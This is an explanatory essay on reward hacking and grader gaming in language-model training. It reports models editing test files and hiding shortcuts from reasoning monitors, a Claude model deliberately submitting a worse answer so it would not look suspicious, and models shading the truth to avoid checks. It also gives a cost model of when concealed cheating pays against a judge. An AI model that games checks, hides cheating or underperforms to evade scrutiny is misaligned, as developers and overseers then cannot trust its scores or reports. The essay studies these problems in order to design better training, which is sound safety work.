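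Reward-seeking and judge gaming are different, but one may lead to the other. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, trained the open models gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on programming tasks where the models learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problem. Højmark and colleagues then tested both models. On comprehensions, the gap in favour of the grader, averaged over the three opposing authorities, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

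The documents didn't mention editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than a single trick. A judge with an exploitable flaw could therefore do lasting harm even if the developer later fixes the flaw, although nobody has yet tested whether the behavior persists after the fix. Kimi's smaller rise may reflect weaker training, which would fit Redwood's independent impression that Kimi learned to reward hack less strongly.

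### Hidden shortcuts in a Google training run

Reward-seeking is easiest to notice in a model's written reasoning, but training can make that reasoning less useful for this purpose. This is one reason the judge in deliberative alignment doesn't see the reasoning during reinforcement learning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures from a run in which the reward process had access to the model's reasoning and put direct pressure on it. Cheng (2026) quotes the main results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

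Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, from 100 to 126, then unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. That is a drop of only about 10% in open discussion, far smaller than the drop in vocabulary. A monitor that searched for suspicious words would have shown a big improvement even though the model was cheating more.

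In a comparable run where the reward process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. This suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the change in the first run. Google describes the first run as small and "not part of any production model", so the result doesn't show that Gemini 4 Argon hides shortcuts.

A model can learn to take a shortcut without mentioning it even if it has no beliefs about a grader. If training punishes mentions of the shortcut but still rewards taking it, trial and error will favour taking it silently.

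### When hidden cheating pays

*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) turns this into a calculation of expected reward. A successful cheat earns $v$. The judge detects open cheating with probability $d_0$ and concealed cheating with probability $d_K$, and a detected cheat forfeits its reward with probability $p$. Cheating costs $k$, and hiding it costs a further $c$. The expected rewards are

$$u_0 = v(1 - p\,d_0) - k \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_K = v(1 - p\,d_K) - c - k$$

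for open and concealed cheating. Suppose that $v$ is 1, both costs are 0.05, and the judge catches 90% of open cheating but only 30% of concealed cheating. On a task that the model can't solve honestly, its options are:

| Action | Without a penalty ($p=0$) | With a penalty ($p=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheat openly | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Cheat and hide it | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Admit failure | 0 | 0 |

The penalty changes the model's highest-reward strategy from open cheating to concealed cheating. It works as designed on cheating that the judge can detect, but the model still has a strong incentive to cheat. Concealment increases the model's reward whenever the penalty it avoids, $vp(d_0 - d_K)$, is larger than the reward it gives up, $c$.

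The argument depends partly on whether hiding misbehaviour lowers a model's score, because a model has no natural dislike of the extra effort. If hiding doesn't lower the score, any reduction in the chance of detection is enough to favour it. Anthropic reported a case in which hiding meant aiming for a lower score. A Claude Mythos model obtained the right answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

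Honest work must also be a poor alternative for the model. If honest work earns $1-e$, concealed cheating beats it only when $e$ is more than $p\,d_K + c + k$, or 0.40 here. If $e$ is the chance that an honest attempt fails, cheating is the better choice on tasks that the model would get wrong more than 40% of the time. This fits the experiments by Lyu's and Wong's teams, where gaming was worse on hard problems.

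Training can't reinforce a cheat that the policy never tries, even if the cheat would score well. This may protect less against a reward-seeking model, which could think of a concealed cheat by reasoning about what the grader checks.

A fixed detection rate is the least realistic assumption, and it probably makes the argument too optimistic, because training pushes the policy towards the judge's blind spots. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) considers a milder case where more surprising answers are more likely to be checked. If the model moves an answer slightly from the truth towards what people expect, the chance of a check falls in proportion to the move, while the loss from the distortion grows much more slowly at first. When the chance of a check rises steeply with surprise, the model gains from shading the truth somewhat, even if it wouldn't gain from outright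 lying.

### Better detection and larger penalties

Better detection helps only if it catches concealed cheating. In the example, catching every open cheat instead of 90% of them would leave the reward for concealed cheating at 0.60. The judge would have to catch more than 90% of concealed cheats before admitting failure became the best option. *Fixed or just hidden?* shows that adding monitors can't raise the reward for concealed cheating, but lowers it only if the new monitors catch cheats that the others miss. Judges in earlier experiments shared errors, which suggests that this will often be hard.

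A developer could also raise the penalty by scoring a caught cheat $-F$ instead of 0. At 30% detection, this removes the incentive for concealed cheating when $F$ is above 2. At 5% detection, $F$ has to exceed 17. With a penalty that large, if the judge also wrongly flags 5% of correct, honest answers, their average reward falls from 1 to about 0.10.

With GRPO, even a huge penalty may not stop a model from breaking a rule if the judge misses most violations. Suppose four answers in a group of eight break the rule, and the judge has a 10% chance of catching each one. Violations it misses earn 1, and the four answers that follow the rule earn 0.5. If each caught violation scores below −4, following the rule earns a higher average reward. But in 66% of such groups the judge catches nothing, and every violation gets an advantage of +1. In the other groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation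 cancels most of the penalty's size. Violations keep an average advantage of about +0.5 however large the penalty is, so training still encourages them.

*TAP* (2026) found much the same in practice with agents that could act at once or check for danger first. Even when the negative rewards were multiplied by 4 or 8, most episodes in risky settings still ended in a violation, and the agents rarely checked. Dropping the division by the standard deviation would keep the penalty at full size. TAP itself gives more weight to the worst outcomes.

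### Rewards that don't depend on catching anyone

Another option is to reward the model for admitting that it couldn't do a task. In the example, an honest report would have to earn more than 0.60 to beat concealed cheating. The better the model can hide its cheating, the closer this reward must be to the full reward for solving the task.

A model might then report failure on a task it could have solved. With a reward of 0.60 for reporting failure, the model does better this way whenever the effort of honest work exceeds 0.40, which is also the point where concealed cheating starts to beat honest work. The developer would therefore need to check some of the reports, so the scheme would again depend on detection.

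Removing the opportunity to cheat is more reliable where it's possible. Redwood's models couldn't have learned to edit the test files without access to them. This is rarely an option in safety training, because the reward usually depends on how a judge rates an answer, and the policy has to write that answer.

These changes only bring what the grader rewards closer to what the developer wants. They wouldn't stop a model from basing its behaviour on what it thinks the grader wants. Højmark and colleagues suggest measuring the gap between grader and developer repeatedly during training, since a sudden rise could be an early sign that the grader is rewarding something the developer didn't intend. They haven't tested this as a warning system. A low score could mean that the model isn't reward-seeking, or only that it didn't recall the documents while working, which happened often in some of their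 tests. More capable models might also notice that the beliefs were planted.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Developers could then change those pressures instead of penalising the behaviour they produce.
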